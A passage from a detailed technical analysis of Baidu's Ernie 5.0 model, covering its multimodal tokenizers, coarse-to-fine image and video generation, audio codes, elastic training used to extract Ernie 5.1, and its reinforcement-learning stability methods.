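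The best evidence comes from much smaller models. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 of them, mostly with up to 4 billion active parameters. Networks that combined images and text from the beginning performed about as well as those with a separate image component, a design called late fusion, and had a slight advantage at small sizes. They also trained faster and used less memory. After some further training, the average score on questions about images was 47.6 for the combined design and 46.8 for late fusion. These results suggest that the combined design is practical, but they don't show that late fusion is clearly worse.

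In that comparison, Shukor and colleagues trained both designs from scratch, and all their models produced only text. The study therefore didn't test Baidu's main complaint, which is about attaching picture and sound generators to a finished language model.

Their results on routing support Baidu's design more clearly. Models that learned where to send tokens did better than models with fixed experts for text and images, on both captioned images and documents that mix the two.

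Tong and colleagues, whose models also generated images, likewise found that learned experts worked better than a fixed sub-network for each modality, chosen by hand. Perplexity fell from 15.06 with the fixed sub-networks to 12.49 with learned experts, and image generation also improved. Size probably explains part of this gain, since their mixture-of-experts models had 13.5 billion parameters in total and their standard model with fixed sub-networks had 2.3 billion, although the number of active parameters was the same.

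A completely shared pool may not be the best arrangement either. When Tong and colleagues reserved one always-active expert for text and one for images and let the router choose the rest, perplexity improved by a tiny amount, from 14.802 to 14.785, and image generation also improved slightly. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), a survey of such designs, treats the influence a token's modality should have on the choice of expert as a matter of degree.

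A model that generates pictures as well as reading them is also at greater risk of having too few experts left for understanding. According to *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026), training to generate sends larger and noisier corrections through the network than training to understand, so with standard routing, generation can take over most of the experts. Baidu describes no such takeover in Ernie 5.0. Rescaling the losses may have helped to prevent one, but Baidu published no test of the model without that step.

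## How images, video and sound enter and leave the model

Converters around Ernie 5.0's shared network bring in images, video and sound, and turn its predictions back into media a person can see or hear. They handle images and video quite differently on the way in and on the way out, but use the same codes for sound in both directions.

### Reading pictures and video

Baidu runs each picture through two encoders. One is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the picture to pick up local detail such as edges and pen strokes. The other is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into patches and uses attention to relate them, so its output captures more of what the picture shows.

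Baidu found that combining the two encoders' features with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small and simple network, made the model worse at understanding pictures. The encoders lay out their information differently across the picture, and their features interfered with each other when combined this way.

Baidu replaced the MLP with a component that merges patches by attention. For a picture, it takes four neighboring patches at a time. Each patch has one vector from the CNN and one from the ViT, and the CNN vectors are adjusted to the same length as the ViT vectors. Attention lets each of the eight vectors take in information from the other seven. The component then averages them into a single vector, which enters the shared network as one token.

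If the encoders divide a picture into 32 × 32 patches, the 1,024 patches become 256 tokens. For video, the component merges 16 patches from four neighboring frames into one token, so four frames of that size also become 256 tokens. Each video frame therefore uses a quarter as many tokens as a separate picture, probably with some loss of detail in fast movement.

Baidu reports that merging by attention beat either encoder alone on a wide range of tests and added little computation. The gains were largest for documents and charts, which makes sense because reading a chart requires seeing both the small lettering and the overall layout. Baidu published no scores for these comparisons, so the size of the gains is unknown.

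The merged vectors skip quantization, which rounds an encoder's output to a limited set of codes. Before rounding, a tokenizer must compress its features into a short vector, and Baidu found that this compression loses some of the meaning a model needs for understanding. But the network can generate a picture only by predicting codes, so Ernie 5.0 encodes pictures differently for understanding and generation.

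### Building a picture from coarse to fine

*Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) introduced the coarse-to-fine method that Ernie 5.0 uses to generate images, under the name "next-scale prediction". Each scale, or resolution, holds corrections to the coarser ones before it.

For example, if a strip of a picture has two positions whose brightness should be 7 and 3, the coarsest scale holds a single value, their average of 5. The next scale holds two corrections, +2 and −2, which restore the original values when added to 5. Real systems use vectors instead of brightness values and round each correction to a code. The later scales supply the local details that make things recognizable, such as the features of a face, according to *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026).

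The network predicts a whole scale at once, so each position can draw on all of the coarser picture, but not on the values the network is choosing for its neighbors at the same time. In text, each word draws only on earlier ones. Baidu wrote software called FlashMask to handle both patterns in one sequence, and reports that it sped up training by more than 20%.

Baidu has not published the grid sizes that Ernie 5.0 uses, but it adopted the coding method of *Infinity* (2024), an image generator from ByteDance. *Infinity*, for example, makes a 1024 × 1024 pixel picture in 13 scales, from a 1 × 1 grid to a 64 × 64 grid. The 13 grids contain 10,521 positions in total. Predicting the finest grid alone, one position at a time, would take 4,096 steps instead of 13.

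The coarse-to-fine method saves steps but needs about 2.6 times as many tokens. According to *Learning to Expand Images for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025), the longer sequence takes more computation, and the system has to keep all the intermediate grids in memory.

### Codes made of bits

The tokenizer describes each position with a short list of numbers and keeps only the sign of each number, which takes one bit. With d bits there are 2^d possible codes, so 3 bits give 8 codes and 32 bits give about 4.3 billion.

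Language models usually calculate a probability for every entry in their vocabulary. If every 32-bit code were an entry, a model with an internal vector of 2,048 numbers would need 8.8 trillion parameters in its final layer alone, more than three times the total Baidu gives for Ernie 5.0. ByteDance's *Infinity* avoids this by predicting each bit separately, which takes about 130,000 parameters in that layer.

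Predicting bits also makes small errors less damaging to training. A number close to zero can easily change sign, which might turn the code 0111 into 1111. As whole numbers, these codes are 7 and 15, which are unrelated vocabulary entries, but three of the four bits are still right.

Longer codes preserve more of a picture. The ByteDance team encoded and decoded photographs, then measured the damage with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. The FID was 1.22 with 16-bit codes and 0.33 with 64-bit codes. But longer codes are harder for a generator to learn. Generators with 125 million and 361 million parameters did better with 16 bits than with 32, while one with 2.2 billion did better with 32, but only after 40,000 training steps.

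Baidu therefore prepared a series of tokenizers, each with more bits than the last, and switched from smaller to larger vocabularies while training Ernie 5.0, so the network learned rough descriptions before finer ones. Baidu credits this with steadier early training and better pictures. The ByteDance results are consistent with this, since the smaller vocabulary did better early on even with the larger generator. Baidu did not publish the number of bits or a comparison with a model that kept one vocabulary throughout.

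Besides training the tokenizers to copy pictures, Baidu trained them against a second network that learned to tell copies from originals, to make the copies look more realistic. It also used existing vision models to keep the codes tied to the meaning of a picture.

### Adding time and position

Baidu first trained the tokenizer on pictures, then used what it had learned as the starting point for a video version. *VideoAR* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in more detail. The paper is by members of Baidu's Ernie team, but its model is separate from Ernie 5.0 and much smaller, with at most 4 billion parameters.

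The model completes every scale of one frame before it starts the next. At each step it predicts

P(scale k of frame t | all earlier frames, the coarser scales of frame t, the prompt)

In VideoAR, the first scale of each new frame starts from the finished previous frame. The tokenizer also compresses time by encoding the first frame alone and each later group of four frames as one, so 17 frames become five. Ji and colleagues generated short clips in 30 steps and 0.86 seconds, whereas the best earlier autoregressive model took 323 steps and 11.27 seconds.

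The rival system InfinityStar generates fixed-length clips and refines each whole clip from coarse to fine, according to *WALL-SS* (2026). Generating video frame by frame instead keeps the order of events explicit, but creates more points where an error can spread from one frame to the next.

Attention by itself ignores order, so the network also needs to know where each token belongs. Baidu gives every token three position numbers, for time, height and width. For text and sound, all three equal the token's place in the sequence. For pictures and video, the first counts frames and the other two locate the token within the frame. In VideoAR's version, a prompt of five text tokens followed by a video with a 2 × 2 grid gets these positions:

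| Token | Time | Height | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth text token | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Frame 1, top left | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Frame 1, top right | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Frame 1, bottom left | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Frame 2, top left | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The top-left corner keeps the same height and width coordinates from one frame to the next, and only its time coordinate changes. Grids of different sizes need another rule. VideoAR gives the single token of a 1 × 1 grid the same position as the top-left token of the 2 × 2 grid. Ernie 5.0 instead lines up the centers of the grids, which puts a coarse token in the middle of the area it describes.

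The three-part code helped a little in a short test by Ji and colleagues. The Fréchet video distance, the video equivalent of FID, fell from 96.04 to 94.95.

### Practice at correcting errors

In ordinary training, the network always receives the correct earlier tokens. But when it generates a picture, it builds on its own predictions, and a mistake at a coarse scale can spoil all the finer scales. Baidu therefore flips some bits of the earlier tokens at random during training, so that the network learns to correct such mistakes.

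For this to work, the right answer has to change along with the error. Suppose an error makes the coarse value 4 instead of 5 in the strip with brightness values of 7 and 3. If the network still learns to add 2 at the first position, it gets 6, so it has to learn to add 3 to reach 7.

Recalculating the targets makes a large difference in practice. In *Infinity*, the FID of generated pictures was 9.76 with ordinary training and 9.69 when the researchers flipped bits but kept the old targets. It improved to 3.48 when they also recalculated the targets.

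Baidu says it trained the network in Ernie 5.0 to correct itself "toward the ground-truth tokens of the current scale", which could mean either the old targets or the recalculated ones. Baidu probably recalculated them, as Ji and colleagues did.

Errors have longer to build up in video. Ji and colleagues started with flip rates between 0% and 25% and raised the range by one percentage point with each frame. They also started each new frame with at least as much damage as the previous one ended with. The two measures together reduced the video distance from 94.95 to 92.50, a much smaller gain than ByteDance's, though after only 1,000 training steps. The Ernie 5.0 report confirms the flipping but does not give the rates or mention an increase over time.

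Another measure hides some earlier frames at random so that the network doesn't rely on them too heavily. In VideoAR, this raised the overall score on VBench, a video benchmark, from 76.22 to 77.00, though the part of the score for matching the prompt fell slightly, from 66.64 to 65.89. Ernie 5.0 also hides frames and limits how far back in the video each frame can look.

The grids' unequal sizes cause a separate problem. In ByteDance's schedule, the first five scales settle the overall layout but contain only 121 of the 10,521 positions, or about 1%. If every position counted equally, training would be mostly about fine detail. Baidu compensates by giving the early predictions more weight.

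### What the diffusion refiner does

The shared network produces pictures and video only at low resolution. A separate diffusion model, which Baidu calls a refiner, then adds the high-resolution detail.

Baidu attributes this to the demands of training. With ByteDance's schedule as a guide, a picture that stopped at the 16 × 16 grid (256 × 256 pixels) would take 521 tokens instead of 10,521. Baidu's training batches grew to 56 million tokens, enough for about 107,000 of the smaller pictures or 5,300 of the larger ones. With fewer examples in a batch, each adjustment to the network is less reliable, and Baidu says training became less stable.

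ByteDance's 2-billion-parameter generator produces the full 1024 × 1024 pixels autoregressively in 0.8 seconds, without a refiner. However, its training budget did not also have to cover text, video and sound. Baidu's use of a refiner therefore looks like a compromise for a network that handles many tasks, rather than something autoregressive generation requires.

The refiner is meant to add detail while preserving the content and layout it receives. Baidu trained it on high-resolution pictures and videos, each paired with a deliberately degraded low-resolution copy. This training was separate, so the diffusion errors never affected the shared network's parameters.

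The refiner fits poorly with Baidu's case for a single unified model, because it is an attached component with its own training method, which is what Baidu objects to in late fusion. But it does less than the attached generator in many late-fusion systems, which draws the picture itself. Ernie 5.0's refiner sharpens a complete picture from the main network. If a user asks for three red cups to the left of a teapot, the shared network must produce the right number, color and arrangement, and the refiner can then improve the edges and the glaze.

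The division is less clear for small details. If a distant face is only a few blurred pixels, or the lettering on a sign is illegible, the refiner has to invent plausible detail. How much it adds therefore depends on the resolution of the shared network's output. Baidu does not give that resolution, the size of the refiner, or any scores without the refiner. A test that checks for the right objects mainly measures the shared network, but a test of sharpness may largely measure the refiner.

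On this evidence, "unified" fairly describes the network that determines what a picture contains, but not the whole system that produces the finished picture. During training, Baidu even ran the tokenizers on different machines from the shared network, because their workloads varied too much from one kind of data to another.

### Sound

The audio tokenizer divides a recording into 12.5 positions a second, each covering 80 milliseconds. It uses residual vector quantization to describe each position with several codes. The first code gives an approximation, and each later code describes the error that still remains. The scales of a picture work on the same principle.

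Baidu designed the first code to carry the meaning of the sound, including the words. It trained this code to match the internal output of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper's output comes at a different rate, so Baidu averaged it to fit the 12.5 positions a second. The remaining codes carry acoustic detail, such as a voice's tone, rhythm and intonation. If two people read the same sentence aloud, their first codes should be similar and their later ones different.

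Baidu's statement that it trained all modalities from scratch is true of the shared network, but the audio codes that network learned from already contained knowledge from Whisper, another company's model. The picture codes likewise contained knowledge from the vision models that helped to shape them.

To read sound, the system looks up a vector for each code and adds up the vectors at each position, so the shared network receives one vector per position however many codes there are. Ten seconds of sound takes 125 positions. Baidu does not give the number of codes per position, but if there were eight, treating each as a separate token would take 1,000 positions. Computation in attention grows roughly with the square of the length, so attention would take up to 64 times as much computation. The model's limit of 128,000 tokens would in principle hold about 2 hours and 50 minutes of sound in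 Baidu's format, but only 21 minutes with eight separate tokens per position.

To produce sound, the model uses what Baidu calls next-codec prediction. Several of the network's top layers have an output for audio codes. The network predicts the first code, adds that code's vector to its working vector for the position, and uses the result to predict the second code in a later layer. One pass through all the layers produces every code for 80 milliseconds of sound, so ten seconds takes 125 passes. A separate decoder turns the codes into a sound wave. For speech, an extra vector in the input sets the speaker's voice without changing the words.

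This arrangement probably has a drawback, because starting the audio predictions before the final layer leaves the network somewhat less computation for the first code, which carries the words, than for a word of text. A mistake in that code can also affect all the later ones. During training, the network always receives the correct code before it predicts the next, and Baidu describes no audio equivalent of bit-flipping.

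Sound fits Baidu's idea of a unified model better than images do, because the model uses the same codes for audio input and output, and the shared network predicts the acoustic detail without a diffusion refiner. The first code's link to words may help explain why audio shares more experts with text than images do.

To generate video with a matching soundtrack, Ernie 5.0 would have to combine the two methods. Baidu describes video and sound generation separately and does not explain how the model would synchronize them. Ji and colleagues show clips on their project's web page from VideoAR-Pro, an early internal prototype for generating video and sound together.

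## Experiments on getting smaller models from one training run

Baidu pre-trained Ernie 5.0's shared network with a method it calls elastic training, so that it could later extract smaller working models. It tested the method on a small model and on an experimental large one. In May 2026 it released Ernie 5.1, which it describes as a smaller model extracted from Ernie 5.0.

### The pre-training recipe

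In the first stage of pre-training, Baidu limited each passage to 8,000 tokens. A second stage, called mid-training, raised the limit to 32,000 and then to 128,000, the released model's limit. Starting with short passages saves computation because attention requires more of it in long ones.

The training software adjusts the parameters once per batch. Early in the first stage, batches grew from 14 million to 56 million tokens, or about 1,750 to 7,000 passages of the maximum length. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose from zero to 0.0001 over the first 2,000 batches (at least 28 billion tokens) and stayed there for the rest of the stage. In mid-training it fell to 0.00001.

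Baidu adapted its text tokenizer to languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. It retrained the tokenizer on UTF-16, an encoding that stores a common Chinese character in two bytes instead of the three used by the more usual UTF-8. It also filtered out long Chinese phrases that ordinary software could split into words, to keep them from filling up the vocabulary. Other filters removed duplicates, low-quality or unsafe material, and benchmark questions.

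The technical report refers to "trillions" of text tokens but gives no total or breakdown by modality. *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), Baidu's paper on a later model, gives a total of 33.5 trillion tokens.

For Ernie 5.0, Baidu used PaddlePaddle, its own software for training neural networks, and stored many of the numbers in eight bits to save memory. It divided the layers into 12 groups and spread the experts over 64 processors, which implies at least 768 processors in all. Some were probably Nvidia chips, because part of the memory software builds on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. But Baidu doesn't give the type or number of chips or the length of the run. Without those figures or the number of tokens, outsiders can't calculate what the model cost to train.

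### How elastic training works

Developers who want a model in several sizes usually train each size separately or compress a large model after training. They can compress it by pruning, which removes parts of the network, or by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the large one. Baidu objects that developers must repeat the compression for every new size, which takes more computing and engineering work.

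Elastic training prepares the smaller sizes during pre-training. For some of the training examples, the software switches off part of the network, and the rest has to predict the tokens without it. The complete network and the smaller ones inside it share the same parameters, so they train together in one run. The software can reduce the network along three dimensions:

| Dimension | What the software reduces | Share of training at the full setting | What a reduced model saves |
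|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Number of layers | 75% | Memory and computation |
| Width | Experts available in each layer | 80% | Memory |
| Sparsity | Experts used for each token | 80% | Computation |

In the earlier routing example, a layer had four experts and the router chose A and B for the token "bank". If the software reduced the width by switching off B, the router would choose A and C. If it reduced the number of experts per token to one, the router would choose only A. If it reduced the depth, the token might skip this layer.

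Baidu doesn't say whether the software makes the three choices independently. If it does, the complete network would be trained on 48% of the examples (0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80). Networks that are smaller in all three dimensions, which are probably the most useful kind, would be trained directly on only 1% (0.25 × 0.20 × 0.20).

The software also picks the reduced set of experts at random. There are about 1.8 billion billion ways to choose 32 experts from 64, so a particular set is unlikely to come up twice. This kind of training can help the network work when experts are missing, but it doesn't prepare one specific smaller model. Baidu still has to decide which experts and layers to keep when it extracts a smaller model, and the technical report doesn't explain how.

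Every smaller model uses token vectors of the same length as the full model's, although Baidu mentions shorter vectors as a possible extension.

### Tests on a small model

Baidu first tested each dimension separately on a mixture-of-experts model with 3.2 billion parameters, of which 454 million were active. The model had 64 experts, normally used eight for each token, and trained on 250 billion tokens. Baidu compared ordinary training with elastic training by validation loss, the error on data kept out of training.

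The loss for one token is normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a model gives "boiling" a probability of 0.6 and that word comes next, the loss is 0.51. With a probability of 0.1, the loss would be 2.30. An average loss of 1.945 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, or a perplexity of 7, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Each additional 0.1 of loss lowers the typical probability by roughly a tenth.

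Baidu reported the losses below. The perplexities follow from them.

| Training method | Setting in the test | Validation loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 layers | 1.945 | 6.99 |
| Elastic depth | 16 layers | 1.941 | 6.97 |
| Elastic depth | 12 layers | 2.137 | 8.47 |
| Ordinary | 64 experts | 1.957 | 7.08 |
| Elastic width | 64 experts | 1.964 | 7.13 |
| Elastic width | 32 experts | 2.218 | 9.19 |
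| Ordinary | 8 experts per token | 1.945 | 6.99 |
| Elastic sparsity | 8 experts per token | 1.969 | 7.16 |
| Elastic sparsity | 4 experts per token | 1.971 | 7.18 |
| Elastic sparsity | 2 experts per token | 2.003 | 7.41 |
| Elastic sparsity | 1 expert per token | 2.175 | 8.80 |

Elastic training did little harm to the full model. With elastic depth, the loss even fell by 0.004, and Baidu suggests that occasionally dropping layers made the model generalize better. A difference this small is weak evidence for that. The ordinary model had a loss of 1.957 in the width test and 1.945 in the other two tests, although Baidu describes only one basic setup. This unexplained gap of 0.012 is three times the drop seen with elastic depth. It is also larger than the reported increase in loss from elastic width, which was 0.007 but would be 0.019 against the lower baseline. Baidu reports no repeated runs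 that would show how much the loss varies by chance.

The most convincing result was for sparsity. After the model had trained with varying numbers of experts, cutting the number per token from eight to four raised the loss by only 0.002. Nearly all the parameters in this model must belong to experts, so the cut reduces the active parameters from 454 million to roughly 260 million. Even with two experts per token, the loss was only 0.034 higher than with eight. However, elastic sparsity raised the loss at the full setting by 0.024 compared with ordinary training, the largest such increase reported, so ordinary training would be better for a company that always intends to use all eight experts.

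Removing layers or experts altogether hurt performance much more. The 12-layer version gave the right token a typical probability about 18% lower than the 16-layer version. Halving the number of experts lowered that probability by about 22%, raising perplexity from 7.13 to 9.19. Baidu describes the effects of this reduced width as "minor performance fluctuations", which is hard to reconcile with such a large increase.

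These experiments also lack two important comparisons. Baidu didn't remove layers or experts from the ordinary model and measure the loss. That test would show how much of the smaller versions' ability comes from elastic training, since an ordinary network might also tolerate some missing parts. Baidu also didn't compare the smaller versions with a 12-layer or 32-expert model trained separately on the same data. Such a model might well have done better, because it would have spent all its training at that size. In the depth test, the smaller networks could have anywhere from one to 15 layers and shared only about 20% of the training. If Baidu divided this share evenly, the 12-layer version got little more than 1%.

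Baidu writes that the depth test used the full model for 80% of the training examples and calls this "consistent with" Ernie 5.0, but its description of Ernie 5.0 gives 75%. One of the numbers may be a mistake, or Baidu may have changed the setting during development. The difference is probably too small to affect the results much.

### The large-scale test

Baidu also tried elastic training on a much larger experimental model called ERNIE 5.0-Exp, whose size the technical report doesn't give. The ERNIE 5.0 model in Baidu's main results scored higher than ERNIE 5.0-Exp on five of the six benchmarks for which Baidu reports scores for both, with a lead of 4.9 points on VisualPuzzle.

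Baidu made two reduced versions of the experimental model. The first was the finished model run with a quarter of the usual experts per token. The second reduced depth, width and sparsity together, keeping 35.8% of the total parameters and 53.7% of the active ones. Baidu extracted this smaller model after the main stage of pre-training, then gave it mid-training and post-training with the same data and methods as the full model.

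Baidu compared the three on seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Main task | Full experimental model | A quarter of the experts per token | Extracted smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 95.00 | 94.10 | about 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 73.35 | 70.70 | 70.93 |
| TAU2 | Agent tasks | 79.35 | 77.34 | 77.23 |
| MMMU | Questions with images | 74.11 | 73.78 | 75.11 |
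| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 83.70 | 84.90 | 84.50 |
| VisualPuzzle | Visual puzzles | 59.93 | 57.98 | 60.39 |
| SimpleVQA | Facts about images | 63.40 | 62.19 | 62.86 |
| Average | | 75.55 | 74.43 | 75.17 |

The extracted model's ZebraLogic score in the table follows from its average and its other six scores.

The version with a quarter of the experts lost 1.12 points on average and ran just over 15% faster. The speedup was small partly because attention still takes as long as before. But Baidu could make this change without further training, so it could offer a faster mode on the same machines.

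The extracted model came within 0.38 points of the full one on average. It scored higher on three of the four image benchmarks, but 2.4 points lower on programming and 2.1 points lower on agent tasks. These are among the main commercial uses of language models, so the average may understate the loss for some customers. Differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance, and Baidu gives no margins of error.

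These results look far better than the small model's, but Baidu measured the small model's losses immediately after switching off layers or experts, whereas the extracted large model first went through mid-training and post-training at its new size. That training probably repaired much of the damage, and Baidu published no scores from before it. The result therefore shows that an extracted model can be a good starting point for further training, not that Baidu can take a model of any size out of Ernie 5.0 and use it immediately.

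The large-scale test also lacks a comparison with a separately trained model of the same size. Such a model might have matched or exceeded 75.17, since later training on the same material can narrow the differences between models. Baidu didn't compare elastic training with pruning or distillation at this scale either. Its argument for elastic training is mainly that it saves computation, but the company doesn't report how much computation the extracted model needed after extraction or how much elastic training added to the original run.

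All seven benchmarks test text or image understanding. None involves sound, video or generating images. Ernie 5.0 uses largely different experts for understanding images and for generating them, so Baidu's results don't rule out that a smaller model could keep most of its image understanding while losing much of its ability to generate images.

### Ernie 5.1 and its training cost

On May 9, 2026, Baidu announced Ernie 5.1, a commercial model made with elastic training. CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6% of industry* (2026) reported that it has about a third of Ernie 5.0's total parameters and half of its active ones. According to the announcement, Baidu made it by extracting the best parts of the larger network. The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* also describes it as one of the family of models that Baidu trained together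 in the Ernie 5.0 run.

If Ernie 5.0 has 2.4 trillion parameters, Ernie 5.1 has about 800 billion, with fewer than 36 billion active. Baidu did not disclose exact counts, according to Codersera's *Baidu ERNIE 5.1*. As shares of Ernie 5.0's, Ernie 5.1's total and active parameters are close to the extracted experimental model's 35.8% and 53.7%, so Baidu may have used a similar configuration.

Codersera also describes Ernie 5.1 as a text-only model. This could have made the extraction easier, because a text-only model can do without many of the Ernie 5.0 experts that mostly process images, video or sound. If Baidu dropped experts on that basis, Ernie 5.1's success is little evidence that a model a third of the size could keep all four modalities.

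Baidu claims that pre-training Ernie 5.1 cost about 6% as much as pre-training other companies' models of similar scale, according to CnTechPost. i-SCOOP's *Ernie 5.1 from Baidu cuts compute costs while chasing top AI models* adds that Baidu claims comparable pre-training performance. Neither report names the models used for comparison.

The 6% figure is plausible because it leaves out most of the computation, which, as The Decoder points out, Baidu had already done for Ernie 5.0. The figure presumably covers the additional pre-training after extraction. For instance, if a comparable model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, Baidu could use 6% of that computation to train Ernie 5.1 on another 1.8 trillion, assuming the same computation per token.

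As a rough estimate, the method might save Baidu about 31% of the cost of pre-training both models. Suppose pre-training Ernie 5.0 cost 100 units. Ernie 5.1 has half as many active parameters, so training a model of its size separately on the same number of tokens would cost about 50. If extraction reduces that to 6%, Ernie 5.1 costs 3 units, and the two models together cost 103 instead of 150. Each further model of the same size would save another 47 units. A company that wanted only the smaller model would spend less by training it directly, at 50 units instead of 103.

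This calculation assumes that elastic training didn't weaken Ernie 5.0 or add to its cost. The 6% also excludes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. According to The Decoder, Baidu rebuilt its reinforcement learning system for Ernie 5.1 and added new stages of post-training. The preview of Ernie 5.1 later scored higher than ERNIE-5.0-0110 on LMArena's text leaderboard, but because post-training changed too, it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from elastic training. Baidu kept Ernie 5.1's weights private, so outsiders can't check its size or compare its parameters with those of Ernie 5.0.

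Baidu pre-trained a later, smaller model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from scratch instead of extracting it from a larger one. It released the weights in November 2026. The model has 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active. It uses a new form of attention and has several routers in each expert layer instead of one. Baidu couldn't have got these features by extracting a model from Ernie 5.0, because an extracted model keeps the design of the larger one.

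## Reinforcement learning after pre-training

After pre-training, Baidu trained Ernie 5.0 with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, the same sequence it says it used for Ernie 4.5. The Ernie 4.5 family had separate text and image models, each with its own post-training, according to Baidu's web page for one of them, *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B PT*. For Ernie 5.0, Baidu combined the different kinds of task in one reinforcement learning program covering several modalities.

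Post-training as a whole raised the model's scores substantially. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, for example, its score rose from 31.94 to 76.21, though the two tests may have used different prompts. Baidu published no scores for the model after fine-tuning alone, so it's unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### Comparing answers to the same question

The methods Baidu adapted have the model write a group of answers to each question, and they reward answers that score above the group's average. If the model writes eight answers, and the verifier gives the two correct ones a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each score gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers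 more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable.

Baidu doesn't say how many answers Ernie 5.0 wrote in each training step. For comparison, *Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports that Ring-1T, a trillion-parameter model from the Ling Team at the Chinese developer Inclusion AI, wrote 3,840 answers per step in its reasoning stage, eight for each of 480 questions. Each answer could be up to 65,536 tokens long.

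Baidu describes three main difficulties with reinforcement learning. A few very long answers can hold up a whole batch. Training is less stable in a network that uses so few of its experts at a time. When every answer to a hard question is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the network learns nothing from the question.

### Long answers and the replay buffer

Baidu says that writing answers takes more than 90% of the time in reinforcement learning. The figure probably comes from *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), which gives it as typical of such training. Zhou, Li and colleagues also measured how much answer length varies on three sets of mathematics problems. More than half of the answers ended within a few thousand tokens, but some ran almost to the limit, which was 32,768 tokens for one set. Processors that finish early have to wait for the longest answer.

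APRIL avoids the wait by starting more answers than it needs. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it started 512, stopped when 256 had finished, and saved the unfinished ones to continue in the next step. On average, it generated tokens 22.5% faster than ordinary training.

Baidu objects that this method favors short answers, which usually come from easier questions. Long answers arrive later, so the difficulty of the training material fluctuates, which Baidu says may slow learning and leave the model worse.

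Zhou and colleagues found little sign of such harm. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was higher with APRIL in eight of 12 comparisons, and the largest drop was 1.6 percentage points. The average gain was 2.1 points, mostly from two runs; without them it was about 0.4. But they tested only mathematics, and only on models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Ernie 5.0 trains on a much wider mix of tasks, so its quick answers might differ from its slow ones in subject and modality as well as difficulty. The concern is therefore reasonable, but Baidu has not shown that the problem occurs.

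Its own method, the unbiased replay buffer, assigns each question to a batch in advance and keeps the batches in order. For example, a batch might have 16 questions and the buffer might hold four batches. If question 11 needs a very long answer, the processors that have finished the other 15 go on to questions 17 to 64. Once the answer to question 11 is complete, the network trains on questions 1 to 16, and much of the next batch is already done.

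The buffer is "unbiased" only in the order of the questions. The model may start an answer before an update and finish it afterward, so part of the answer comes from an older version of the model. The same happens in APRIL, where about 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from answers begun earlier.

Baidu published no speed or accuracy figures for the buffer. The closest evidence comes from Ring-1T, whose training system also carries unfinished answers over to the next step. *Every Step Evolves* reports that this made writing answers about 2.5 times as fast and the whole step about 1.5 times as fast, with similar benchmark scores. These figures imply that writing answers had taken about 56% of each step, well short of 90%. But Ring-1T's system trains on whichever answers have finished once they total a set number of tokens, so its results support continuing unfinished answers but don't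 measure the benefit of keeping questions in order.

### Two programs with different probabilities

Developers usually generate the answers with one program and calculate the changes to the network with another. Both load the same parameters but do the arithmetic slightly differently, so they get slightly different probabilities for the same token. A mixture of experts can magnify the difference. In the earlier routing example, the adjusted scores of experts B and C were 0.52 and 0.53, so a small rounding difference could lead one program to use C and the other to use B.

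The mismatch can also grow during training. According to a theorem in *Every Step Evolves*, under certain conditions each step multiplies it by at least a fixed factor greater than 1. If that factor were 1.01, the mismatch would be at least 2.7 times as large after 100 steps.

Baidu reduced the mismatch at its source by using the same low-precision operations in both programs. It also used a method called Rollout Router Replay, in which the training program reuses the choices of experts from when the model wrote the answer. To deal with the mismatch that remained, it adapted IcePop, a clipping method from the Ling Team. For each token, IcePop calculates

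k = probability in the training program / probability in the answering program

If k lies between two limits, IcePop multiplies the token's effect on training by k. Otherwise it discards the token. Ring-1T used limits of 0.5 and 5. If the answering program gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the training program gave it 0.16, k is 0.8 and the token counts at 80% of its normal weight. If the training program gave it only 0.05, k is 0.25 and IcePop discards the token.

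Baidu combined IcePop with GSPO, a method that measures how far the network has changed over a whole answer instead of token by token. It had already used the two together on Ernie-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking. In its first version for Ernie 5.0, Baidu took the geometric mean of k over each answer and discarded the answer if the mean fell outside the limits. For example, four tokens with k values of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.49. With Ring-1T's limits, this version would discard the whole answer, whereas the original IcePop would keep the last token.

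### Entropy collapse

The first version caused what Baidu calls entropy collapse. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model's way of choosing its next action, here the next token, and policy entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the options. The formula is the same as for normalized entropy but without the division by log N, and each p is now the probability of one possible next token. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 with natural logarithms. If one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is 0.17.

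Collapse usually means that entropy falls close to zero early in training. The model then writes nearly the same answer every time and stops discovering better ones. Baidu uses the term for any sharp rise or fall in entropy. It says that collapse gradually weakens a multimodal model's ability to combine information from text, pictures and sound, but gives no measurements of this.

Baidu blames the collapse on discarding whole answers, which removed many low-entropy ones from training. Its revised version applies the limits to individual tokens but keeps GSPO's whole-answer calculation for the update. Baidu's formula doesn't make clear how the token results combine into a weight for the answer.

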